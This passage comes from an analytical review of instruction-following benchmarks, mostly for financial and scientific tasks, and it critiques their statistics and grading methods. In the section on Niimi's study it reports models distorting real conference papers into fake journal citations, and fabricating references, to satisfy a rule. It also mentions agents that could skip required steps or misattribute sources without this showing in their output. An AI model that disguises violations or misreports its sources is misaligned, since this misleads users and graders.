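- *Distractor addition* adds one more constraint that is compatible with the others. The program does not score the added constraint.
- *Reconfiguration* changes a parameter, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the constraint has no parameter, the task changes instead.

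A language model wrote the variants, and a second model, given the checking code in its prompt, screened them for errors. In a test with 3,000 deliberately flawed variants, the screening model caught 2,997. It also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts, many of which were flawed or ambiguous. Dong and colleagues corrected those before testing the models. Faulty prompts may therefore have caused some of the failures in earlier IFEval results.

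The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants under strict scoring. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table's last column shows what reliable@10 would be if a model passed every version at its rate on the original prompts and the ten results were independent.

| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions | Relative fall | All ten, if independent |
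|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's lower all-ten score doesn't show that it did worse on the variants on average. Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if all ten are equally difficult. GPT-5 failed at least one version in 21.6% of the groups, but if it failed exactly one each time, it passed 97.8% of all prompts, which is higher than its score on the originals.

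GPT-5's failures were not confined to a few difficult prompts. If it had always failed on the same 4% of groups and never on the rest, reliable@10 would have stayed at about 96%. One successful trial of a prompt template is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working when an employee rewords it or changes a limit.

Rephrasing caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for prompts with a distractor. Model rankings also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten versions.

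Dong and colleagues also tried generating several replies to each prompt and using a code check to select one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open models, did with one. A bank could do the same with its own formatting rules before sending out a document, but only for rules that a program can check.

### FIFE: code checks for financial instructions

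*Financial Instruction Following Evaluation (FIFE)* (Matlin, Siddharth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to finance, with 88 human-written prompts for financial analysis tasks. The constraints are "chainable", which means that a prompt can combine several of them and the program still checks each one separately. The separate results are also useful for training, because they show which requirement a reply missed, while a single pass or fail does not.

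Matlin and colleagues tested 53 models without worked examples in the prompt and compared three groups. Proprietary models are available only through their developers' services, open-weight models can run on a user's own computers, and fully open-source models usually also come with their training data and code. The table gives the best score in each group, the number of prompts it is based on, and a 95% confidence interval.

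| Best model among | Strict | Loose | 95% interval for the strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 76.1% (67 of 88) | 79.5% (70) | 67% to 85% |
| Proprietary models | 65.9% (58 of 88) | 70.5% (62) | 56% to 76% |
| Fully open-source models | 45.5% (40 of 88) | 48.9% (43) | 35% to 56% |

All six scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 88, so they are almost certainly prompt-level accuracy. The 76.1% score therefore reflects a higher success rate on individual constraints. With three independent constraints per prompt, a model that met each one 91% of the time would get about this score. Loose scoring adds only three or four prompts per model, so stray asterisks and opening pleasantries explain few of the failures. Even the best model broke at least one constraint in 18 of the 88 prompts under loose scoring.

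### What 88 prompts can show

The confidence intervals treat the 88 prompts as a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. The margin of error for a score p on n prompts is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the top score of 76.1%, this is 1.96 × √(0.761 × 0.239/88), or 8.9 percentage points. The same score on IFEval's 541 prompts would have a margin of 3.6 points.

Matlin and colleagues describe a clear hierarchy, with the best open-weight model ahead of the best proprietary one by 10.2 points, or nine prompts. If the two models had taken separate sets of 88 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be 13.3 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of the proprietary model to 24 points in favour of the open-weight one, so the result would not establish which is better.

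Both models took the same prompts, so they can be compared more sharply by counting the prompts that only one of them passed. If the open-weight model alone passed nine and the proprietary model alone passed none, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split only about 0.4% of the time. If those counts were 23 and 14, the lead would still be nine, but equally good models would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time. The result reaches the conventional 5% threshold only if the proprietary model alone passed four prompts or fewer, and the totals don't determine that number.

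We have some reason to expect the models to disagree on few prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues tested more general constraints and found that most models pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones. If the same holds for financial prompts, the open-weight model's lead may well be real.

Each row in the table also shows the best of several models, and the best score in a group usually includes some luck. Suppose ten models would each pass 70% of such prompts in the long run. If their results on 88 prompts were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77% or 78% on average. Testing the models on the same prompts reduces this effect, but the best score still tends to be too high. The effect grows with the number of models, so comparing the best of each group can favour the largest group.

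The other differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The best fully open-source model trails the open-weight leader by 30.7 points and the proprietary leader by 20.5 points. The margin of error on the 20.5-point gap is about 14 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

So FIFE supports the conclusion that the best fully open-source model tested was behind the other two leaders, and that none of the 53 models complied fully, but it leaves the order of the top two uncertain. An abstract for the benchmark under its earlier name, *Instruction Following for Finance*, is worded more cautiously, with open-weight models described as able to "meet or surpass" proprietary ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap between two models would require about 300 prompts, if the results were independent. The scores date from 2025, so they don't rank the models available in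 late 2026.

Errors in the checks can also distort scores. Each prompt is worth 1.1 points, so faulty checks on five prompts could move a score by more than the difference between strict and loose scoring. The confidence intervals don't cover such errors, because a larger sample of prompts with the same fault would have the same bias.

### What the checks miss

Simple checks for the five constraints in the free cash flow example would go wrong in both directions.

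| Constraint | What the program looks for | Breaks the constraint but passes | Meets the constraint but fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal place | Digits after the point in numbers followed by "%" | "12.43 per cent (down from 15.1%)" | "12.4 per cent" |
| Use the restated figures | The word "restated" | "On restated figures, 13.1%", which is the old margin | "12.4%", with no mention of the restatement |
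| Cite the page | "Page" or "p." and a number | "p. 999", in a report of 200 pages | "Annual report, 61" |
| No investment recommendation | Forbidden words such as "buy", "sell" and "attractive" | "Investors should add to their holdings" | "The company plans to sell its head office" |
| Open with a warning | "Warning" as the first word | "Warning signs are absent" | "Caution: the margin fell by 2.7 points" |

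Better code would fix some of these. A program could accept "per cent" as well as the symbol, or compare the cited page with a reference. Equivalent notation is harder to handle, because there is often one more way to write the same thing. If a prompt requires the formula for return on equity in LaTeX, a program that searches for `\frac{profit}{equity}` will reject `\dfrac{profit}{equity}`, although both print the same fraction at different sizes. This problem is common in financial benchmarks, since $248.6m, USD 248.6 million and $248,600 thousand are all the same amount.

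A program can also pass an output for the wrong reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows graded answers from one test run. One prompt required quotations nested at least three levels deep, and the program marked the reply correct even though its deepest nesting appears to be two levels. The program may have counted the apostrophe in "one's" as a quotation mark. A check for bracketed negative numbers or footnote marks in financial text could go wrong in a similar way.

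Better patterns won't remove the limit shown in the recommendation row. A longer list of forbidden words would catch more recommendations, but it would also reject more sentences that don't recommend anything, because whether a sentence is advice depends on its meaning. A reader has to judge requirements like this, so some benchmarks use rubrics written by experts instead.

The problem affects which constraints benchmarks include. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use have no easily checked answer, and that IFBench's constraints can seem contrived as a result. *LIFT* (2026) notes that the constraints in earlier work, including the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, concern format, style or structure and do not test whether a reply includes particular content. It also notes that they apply to the whole output, whereas an analyst might want only the risk paragraph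 to stay under 80 words. LIFT's benchmark adds constraints on content and on individual parts of the output.

A format check also passes a wrong number in the right format, and a reply may pass by repeating the required keywords without answering the question. *Jais 2* gives a zero score to incoherent or excessively repetitive replies, as it does to replies in the wrong language. This guards against the crudest cases but would not catch a fluent reply with the wrong margin.

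Code can also check the number if it can calculate it. *FormaFin* (2026) does this for loan covenants, the conditions a lender places on a borrower's finances. A small language model translates each clause into a formula, and the program compares the formula's result with another model's answer. It flags answers that fall outside set tolerances and any question the formula can't answer.

The formulas caught 98.0% to 99.7% of the errors made by open models and 95.6% of those made by a leading proprietary model. One weak model answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, but 99.0% of the answers the program accepted from it were correct. The program also wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. This rate fell to at most 0.8% for clauses on which two separately built translators provably agreed. Those clauses covered 89% of the questions.

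Like other answer checks, FormaFin's formulas do not detect a missing page number or a forbidden remark. A financial benchmark could run them alongside format checks on the same reply to catch both a wrong margin and a violated rule about decimal places.

Neither would catch most process violations. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that code checks work only when compliance is visible in the output text. A word counter can check a length limit, but a model told to read each file individually may produce the same text even if it skips half of them. Similarly, a program could detect the journal entry posted without approval only from a record of the agent's actions.

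## Studies that score the answer and the constraints on the same output

To find out how often a correct answer hides a violation, a study has to score the answer and the constraints on the same output. Each output then falls into one of four groups:

| | Met every constraint | Broke at least one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Correct and compliant | Correct but in violation |
| **Wrong answer** | Compliant but wrong | Wrong and in violation |

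Answer-only grading gives full marks to every output in the top row, so it misses the violations in the top right cell. Several studies since 2025 let us estimate, or at least bound, how many outputs fall in that cell.

### Maths problems with constraints attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark built from 420 maths problems, from primary-school word problems to competition questions. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The 15 constraints include word limits, a ban on commas, capital letters only, and a fixed closing phrase such as "Any other questions?". None of them affects which answer is correct, so an answer check can't detect a violation.

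A code check scores each constraint as 1 (met) or 0 (broken). For a prompt with n constraints, C₁ to Cₙ, there are two compliance scores:

```
hard accuracy = C₁ × C₂ × ... × Cₙ
soft accuracy = (C₁ + C₂ + ... + Cₙ) / n
```

Averaged over all prompts, hard accuracy equals prompt-level accuracy, and soft accuracy is constraint-level accuracy with every prompt weighted equally.

Correctness is a separate score. It is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference, whether or not the reply met the constraints.

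Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The most compliant, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.71% of prompts and answered 64.29% correctly.

### A lower bound on the hidden violations

The two rates for each model are enough to work out a minimum for the top right cell. Let C be the share of outputs with a correct answer and F the share that met every constraint. Outputs that did both are a subset of those that met every constraint, so they make up at most F of the total. The remaining correct outputs must have broken something:

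```
correct but in violation = C − (correct and compliant) ≥ C − F
```

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B answered 284 prompts correctly (C = 67.62%) and met every constraint in 65 (F = 15.47%). Even if all 65 compliant outputs were also correct, at least 219 outputs, or 52% of the total, had the right answer but broke a constraint.

| Model | Correct | Met every constraint | Correct but in violation (minimum) | Minimum as a share of correct answers |
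|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 67.62% | 15.47% | 52% | 77% |
| s1-32B | 60.95% | 20.95% | 40% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.00% | 43.81% | 26% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.29% | 50.71% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.14% | 27.86% | 4% | 13% |

The minimum share of outputs that are correct but break a constraint is above zero for all 23 models, with a median of 22%. The true share equals this minimum only if every compliant output was also correct, which is unlikely for models that get a third or more of the problems wrong. The true share also can't exceed the total share of outputs that broke a constraint, so for Qwen3-32B it is between 26% and 56%. It would be 39% if correctness and compliance were unrelated.

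Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of four models into the four groups. They report that the correct-and-compliant group was smaller than either of the mixed groups, and conclude that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. The group sizes don't establish this trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B answered 32% of problems correctly and fully complied on 28%. If correctness and compliance were independent, 9% of its outputs would be correct and compliant, 23% correct but in violation, and 19% compliant but wrong. The correct-and-compliant group would be the smallest of the three because both successes are uncommon. The same is true of two of the other three models, and the fourth is borderline.

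Testing models on the same problems with and without the constraints gives better evidence of interference. Adding constraints lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B fell from 71.43% to 64.29%, and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. Some of this drop may occur because the constraints themselves, such as a tight word limit or an unfamiliar language, can make a problem harder to solve.

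### Longer reasoning and compliance

Fu and colleagues also divided the outputs of three models into six groups by the length of the reasoning, and found that compliance with the constraints fell as length increased. This comparison alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning reduces compliance, because hard problems lead to longer reasoning and may also make a model less likely to follow the constraints.

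They therefore lengthened the reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop. Soft accuracy on the easiest problems fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight. Since the problems were the same each time, difficulty can't explain the decline.

In a third experiment, they trained the same model further with different limits on reply length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it met every constraint in 19.05% of prompts and averaged 28.73% on a set of maths tests. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.29% and 39.82%. The gain in maths is large, but the drop in compliance is 20 prompts out of 420, which is near the edge of what chance could produce, and the two limits in between gave almost identical compliance.

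Their explanation is that long working puts more text between the constraint and the final answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the working. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint in 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81%, but its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. These figures imply that between 26% and 56% of its outputs were correct but violated a constraint before the change, and between just under 5% and 41% after it. With the same change, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than one point, while its correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

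All 23 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The 52% figure shows that a model can solve the problems well and still follow the constraints badly, but it can't be used to estimate how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

### Newer models and scientific constraints

*SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to more recent models and to constraints closer to professional work. Its 2,527 questions cover five sciences. The constraints include the unit of the answer, the number of decimal places or significant figures, and the formula or method to use. An automatic check confirmed that each added general constraint left the reference answer unchanged. Human annotators then reviewed every question and revised 884.

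GPT-5.2 scored highest, meeting every constraint in 65.67% of questions on average across the five sciences. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model with only 14 billion parameters, scored 53.14%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 50.02% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 47.37%. Scores also varied by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.12% in physics and 26.31% in chemistry. Shen and colleagues conclude that scientific correctness and compliance are only weakly linked.

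Constraints on method are harder to score than constraints on format, because the grader has to read the working. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of university-level science problems, uses a model judge for this and audits correctness separately. The judge considers one constraint at a time and marks each item on a supplied list of evidence points yes or no. It is told not to infer missing evidence. It must also verify that any check claimed in a reply is right and fits the rest of the working.

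The same approach would suit the earlier return-on-equity example, where the instruction is to divide by average equity. One evidence point could be that the reply gives both opening and closing equity, and another that it divides profit by their mean. A reply that used year-end equity would fail the second point even if its answer was within the tolerance.

### Company assistants

Companies that run an assistant often write its instructions, while customers or employees ask the questions. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested this arrangement with 600 queries from the software company Yellow.ai. Each of 13 models received a query, retrieved passages and instructions for one of five roles, such as an IT support agent. The instructions covered tone, format, permitted topics and procedures such as when to escalate.

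A model judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, counted the instruction violations and classified each reply as correct, hallucinated (containing unsupported information) or abstaining. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 0.86 on accuracy, but GPT-4.1-mini had almost 50% more violations (1,077 compared with 731).

The comparison is flawed because Tripathi and colleagues define a correct reply as one that gives accurate information "while following all instructions", so a correct reply can't contain a violation. GPT-4.1-mini had 516 correct replies out of 600, which means all 1,077 violations would have to be in the other 84, or about 13 in each. That is hard to believe, and the judge probably gave little weight to instruction following when it assessed accuracy. But nobody can tell from the totals how much the definition affected the scores.

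The violation count doesn't show how many replies contained a violation, so the lower bound used for MathIF isn't available here. Claude 4 Sonnet also judged its own replies and may have been lenient with them. That doesn't affect the comparison between two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. o4-mini had fewer violations (812 against 1,077) and lower accuracy (0.78 against 0.86), partly because it declined to answer 16% of the queries.

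Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG* from 491 real queries in Chinese company systems and gave each an average of 8.4 constraints. One hundred of the queries are financial, mostly about investment advice and the interpretation of policy. These average 8.74 constraints each, more than in any of the other five fields except medicine. About five of those constraints concern the form, content or style of the reply, and fewer than two concern the handling of evidence, such as citing sources or reporting a conflict between documents.

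A typical request might be for a table of third-quarter revenue by region, with "Data Unavailable" in place of any missing figure and both sources cited if the audit and management reports disagree. A reply that picks one of two conflicting figures without mentioning the conflict would look complete to the reader.

The best of 13 models met 83.8% of the constraints when the retrieved documents included irrelevant material, but it met all of them in only 26.8% of replies. Miao and colleagues chart the results by field for five of the models and describe the same sharp fall in all six fields, including finance.

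Their judge was fairly lenient. It was told to put substance over form, and it counted a conditional constraint as met whenever the condition didn't arise. Suppose two of a prompt's eight constraints don't apply for this reason, and the reply meets four of the other six. The reply scores 75%, but it would score 67% if the judge left those two out. The share of constraints met may therefore overstate how well models handled the constraints that applied.

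Miao and colleagues have no reference answers, so instead of correctness they measure faithfulness (the share of a reply's claims that the documents support) and coverage (how much of the relevant information the reply includes). Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest faithfulness, 76.8%, but fully complied with the company's instructions in only 19.5% of replies. The most compliant model, a large Qwen3 reasoning model, had a faithfulness of 67.1%.

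When documents contradicted one another, even the best model pointed out the conflict in only 44.3% of cases. All 13 models pointed out conflicts more often when the prompt contained an explicit rule about evidence. The comparison wasn't controlled, so prompts with such rules may differ in other ways. But it suggests that firms should state the requirement explicitly, since models often don't treat it as an implicit professional norm.

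### Financial search and missing evidence

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most relevant study for finance. It has 123 tasks, written by more than 50 finance experts, for agents that search the web for financial information. Each task has its own rubric, and there are 701 yes-or-no criteria across all the tasks. They cover finding the right data, identifying suitable sources, and calculating and presenting the answer.

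One task is to calculate Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all American social media advertising revenue in 2025. The question names the two sources to use and asks for two decimal places. The answer is 72.45%. The rubric has seven criteria:

- two for identifying the sources
- two for the figures taken from them, including Meta's revenue in each quarter
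- one for adding up the quarters
- one for the division
- one for reporting 72.45% with the required precision and unit

Claude Opus 5 met the largest share of criteria, 87.59%, but it met every criterion in only 69.11% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.45% of criteria but met every criterion in more tasks (71.54%), even though it produced no valid output for six tasks, which count as failures.

If criteria failed independently, a pass rate of 87.59% per criterion and an average of 5.7 criteria per task would give a full pass rate of about 47%, well below the actual 69.11%. The criteria in a FinFIRST task depend on one another, since an agent that extracts the wrong revenue figure will also get the percentage wrong, so failures cluster in the same tasks. The constraints in EnterpriseRAG are less related, and the best model's full compliance rate of 26.8% is close to the 23% or so that independence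 would predict.

Wang and colleagues looked for correct answers with missing evidence by dividing rubrics into an answer part and an evidence part. They could do this for 118 tasks, which gave 1,770 attempts by 15 models. Models passed the whole answer part in 1,150 attempts but failed at least one evidence criterion in 201 of these (17.48%). This failure rate ranged from 8.70% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.62% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

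About one correct answer in six (17.48%) lacked complete evidence. That figure could overstate how often answer-only grading would miss a violation, because the questions may not have explicitly required some of the missing evidence. For example, the Meta question names the sources but doesn't explicitly ask the agent to list the quarterly figures, and a reply without them still loses an evidence criterion.

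It could also be too low, because the answer part is stricter than an ordinary answer check. A reply of 72.5% fails the precision criterion and counts as wrong, although a grader that tolerates rounding would accept it. A reply that gives 72.45% without the sum of the four quarters also counts as wrong, because the judge is instructed to fail any required calculation step the reply omits. Answer-only grading would probably pass both replies, but neither would be among the 201.

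The judge, GLM-5.1, had access only to the final reply, not the agent's searches, so an agent that opened the right filing but didn't mention it would fail the source criterion. This is a reasonable measure of what a reader can verify, but it doesn't show how the agent found the number. On a sample of 50 graded replies, the judge agreed strongly with finance experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (which corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect).

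### A combined score for code

A program can also run correctly and still break the developer's rules. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a web page for registering new users. The instructions require the program to encrypt stored passwords and reject badly formed email addresses. The model's code runs, but it stores the passwords as plain text and doesn't check the addresses.

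CIFE has 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. Its combined score is the share of outputs that are fully correct and meet every constraint, which is the top left cell of the four-way table. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 14 models, with full compliance on 84.0% of tasks and a combined score of 72.0%. GPT-4o reached 65.6% and 47.9% on the same two measures.

Subtracting the combined score from full compliance gives the share of outputs that met every constraint but weren't completely correct. It is 12.0% for o3-mini, 17.7% for GPT-4o and 32.8% for Qwen3-8B. A benchmark that checks only constraints would pass these outputs. The share that were correct but broke a constraint can't be calculated exactly, because Gunnu and colleagues don't report correctness on its own. For GPT-4o it is at most 34.4%, the share of all outputs that broke a constraint.

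The two halves of the combined score also overlap. GPT-4o-mini judged both, and its prompt for correctness defines completely correct code as code that "fully satisfies the instruction". If that instruction includes the constraints, an output can lose both marks for a single violation. Some constraints also specify what the code should do, such as returning the right error code when a product doesn't exist.

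### Faulty working without a broken instruction

A correct answer can also rest on faulty working, which is easy to confuse with an instruction violation. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tests for faulty working with 2,900 financial problems generated by computer programs. The program behind each problem also calculates every intermediate result, so the grader can compare a model's steps with the reference steps. The only instruction a model could violate is to give a numbered step-by-step solution.

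On FinChain, GPT-4.1 gave the right final answer to 84.66% of the problems and scored 65.34 on the main measure, which weights the steps at 90% and the final answer at 10%. Its score for the steps alone was therefore about 63. Fin-R1, a small finance model, got only 52.76% of the answers right but scored about 59 on the steps. The two models were 32 points apart on answers and fewer than five apart on steps.

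A step earns credit for how closely its wording matches the reference as well as for its number, so a correct step in different words gets less than full marks. GPT-4.1's score of 63 therefore doesn't mean that 37% of its steps were wrong. Some of the gap between the two scores may reflect only differences in phrasing, though an article from MBZUAI, the university behind the study, treats the gap as a sign of broken reasoning (*A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step*, 2026).

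The human ratings suggest that good answers and good working usually go together. Financial experts rated 100 replies from five models on the quality of the process and the accuracy of the answer, and the two ratings had a rank correlation above 0.94. Xie and colleagues deliberately chose models of very different ability, which tends to raise the correlation. Even so, the sample can't have included many replies with a perfect answer and terrible working.

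Whether faulty working also violates an instruction depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks what $10,000 will be worth after a year at 6% interest. If the model writes down a wrong intermediate figure but ends with the right total, it has broken no instruction. If the prompt says to compound monthly and the model compounds once a year, it has violated an instruction about method, even if its arithmetic is correct. It would answer $10,600 instead of $10,616.78.

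FinChain would accept that answer because it allows a difference of up to 5% in both the steps and the final answer. Xie and colleagues base this tolerance on the thresholds auditors use to decide whether an error matters. A benchmark could use their method to check whether a response followed a prescribed formula, since the method already includes the correct value of every step, but it would need a much smaller tolerance.

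### Where the two scores rise together and where they diverge

Models that give better answers also tend to follow constraints better. In MathIF's published results, the correlation between correctness and full compliance across 23 models is 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *The Instruction Gap*, the correlation between accuracy and the number of violations across 13 models is −0.72, so more accurate models tended to have fewer violations. That correlation may be partly due to the overlapping definition. In EnterpriseRAG, the correlation between faithfulness and full compliance is 0.59. The last two figures are rough because they come from only 13 models, many of them from the same few developers.

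Among the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested on MathIF, the better problem-solvers were generally more compliant, which seems to conflict with their claim that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply. The trade-off appears when the same model is compared before and after training. For example, training Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions and then with rewards for correct answers raised its average maths score from 13.59% to 32.82% but cut its full compliance from 15.95% to 7.62%. Both findings can be true because developers of stronger models usually improve several abilities at once, whereas this training rewarded only correct answers.

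Easy tasks also raise both scores. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.33% of the primary-school problems but on only 18.33% of those from AIME, the hardest competition in the set. Correctness and compliance can therefore rise together on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, even if neither affects the other.

The relationship is too loose for choosing between models whose answers are about equally good. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and Qwen3-32B were within three points of each other on correctness and 28 points apart on full compliance. FinFIRST shows the same problem with newer models and financial tasks:

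| Model | Correct answers (of 118) | Correct with complete evidence | Share of correct answers with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 84 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 82 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 89 | 70 | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78 | 51 | 34.6% |
| Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin | 70 | 63 | 10.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 differ by two correct answers, but by 12 when the evidence must also be complete. Gemini 3.7 Flash has eight more correct answers than Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin, but 12 fewer correct answers with complete evidence. The second comparison deserves some caution because the team behind FinFIRST belongs to the organisation that develops the Ling model, and each model had only one run. Across all 15 models, the number of correct answers correlates only weakly (about −0.3) with the share of those answers that lacked evidence, so a model's accuracy on these tasks is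 a poor guide to whether an analyst could trace its figures.

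## Experiments in which compliance and answer quality move apart

Comparisons between models show whether good answers and compliance tend to go together, but models differ in size, training data and much else. An experiment can hold the model or the task fixed and change one thing. Researchers have varied the use of step-by-step reasoning, the number of constraints in the prompt, and the reward used in training.

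### Reasoning switched on and off

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same tasks with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The tasks came from IFEval and from ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions have constraints that can depend on one another. Reasoning lowered the share of constraints met for all but one model on IFEval and every model on ComplexBench.

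| Model | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, no reasoning | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

Li and colleagues then read the cases in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something useful that broke one. Replies ran over word limits, used commas where none were allowed, or continued after a required closing phrase.

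Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, measured the change for each type of constraint. The Qwen3 models have a built-in reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so the model and the wording of the task stay the same. Across five sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered prompt-level accuracy on IFEval by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and the direction depended on the constraint:

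| Group of constraints | Examples | Change with reasoning, Qwen3 | Change, four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word counts, letter counts, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form (9 types) | No commas, capitals only, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other (11 types) | Forbidden words, JSON, number of bullet points | +0.6 points | +1.6 to +4.1 |

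Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Qwen3 column was bound to show a contrast. Tencent's Hunyuan models are a fairer test because their results were not used to form the groups, and all four show the same pattern. The share of prompts that flipped is harder to interpret, because Dong and colleagues found that rewording an IFEval prompt can also turn a pass into a fail, and Senthil Kumar did not test an equally small change unrelated to reasoning for comparison.

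Length accounts for much of the drop in compliance with exact-form rules, since a longer reply has more places for a stray comma. The loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 among pairs of replies with similar lengths. A model's attention to a rule while reasoning also poorly predicted whether it followed the rule. For planning constraints, the correlation between the reasoning's relevance to the constraint and the reply's compliance was about 0.02.

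The two studies disagree about word limits. Li and colleagues list them among the instructions that models follow less well with reasoning, while Senthil Kumar lists them among those that models follow better. The studies used different models and different ways of inducing reasoning, so both may be right. Senthil Kumar's pass rates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than Li and colleagues' classification of examples. A rule about decimal places resembles the exact-form group, so a bank that turns on reasoning to improve its calculations should check whether the model starts breaking such rules.

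### References altered to fit the rule

Neither study scored the quality of the answers. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) measured compliance and factual accuracy on the same outputs. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on a topic in computer science, where much of the best-known work appears at conferences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each covered 25 topics with reasoning and 25 with little or none, which gave 250 references per setting. The models had no search tools, had to fill in every field, and could not add an explanation. Twenty students looked up the references in Google Scholar.

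| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion: real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication: no such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Remainder: real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |
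| Authenticity score (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.37 |

(Niimi's table of errors gives 8.8% for the first fabrication figure, but the published count of 20 references out of 250 is 8.0%.)

Without reasoning, the usual failure was easy to see because the model cited a conference paper and labeled it as one. With reasoning, some failures were much harder to spot. One reply listed Autoformer, a real NeurIPS paper on forecasting, as an article in an IEEE journal, with a volume and page numbers to match. An agent told to cite only audited accounts could similarly take a figure from a press release and attribute it to audited accounts.

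The authenticity score is 2 for a real paper with accurate details, 1 for a real paper with errors and 0 for a fabrication, whether or not the paper meets the journal rule. The score rose slightly for GPT-5.2, whose share of fully accurate references went from 56% to 66%, and fell for Gemini, whose share went from 63% to 49%. More than a third of the references from the models without reasoning contained an error or did not exist, so Niimi's description of those models as factually accurate is generous.

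Most of the improvement in compliance was genuine, which complicates Niimi's conclusion that reasoning replaces visible violations with distortions that are hard to detect. The remainder row, calculated here by subtracting the three kinds of error from 100%, gives the share of references that were real journal articles, though some may have had small errors in their details. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 154 references, while distortions and fabrications together rose by 22 and real journal articles rose by 132. Gemini's violations fell by 100, while distortions and fabrications rose by 30 and real journal articles rose by 70.

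False references still rose from 32 to 54 for GPT-5.2 and from 32 to 62 for Gemini, and a code check that only looked for a journal name would pass nearly all of them. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 20 fabrications to 27. The prompt also ruled out the best response, which was to give fewer than ten articles or explain the problem. Allowing this might reduce distortions.

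### Constraints added to tasks the model could already do

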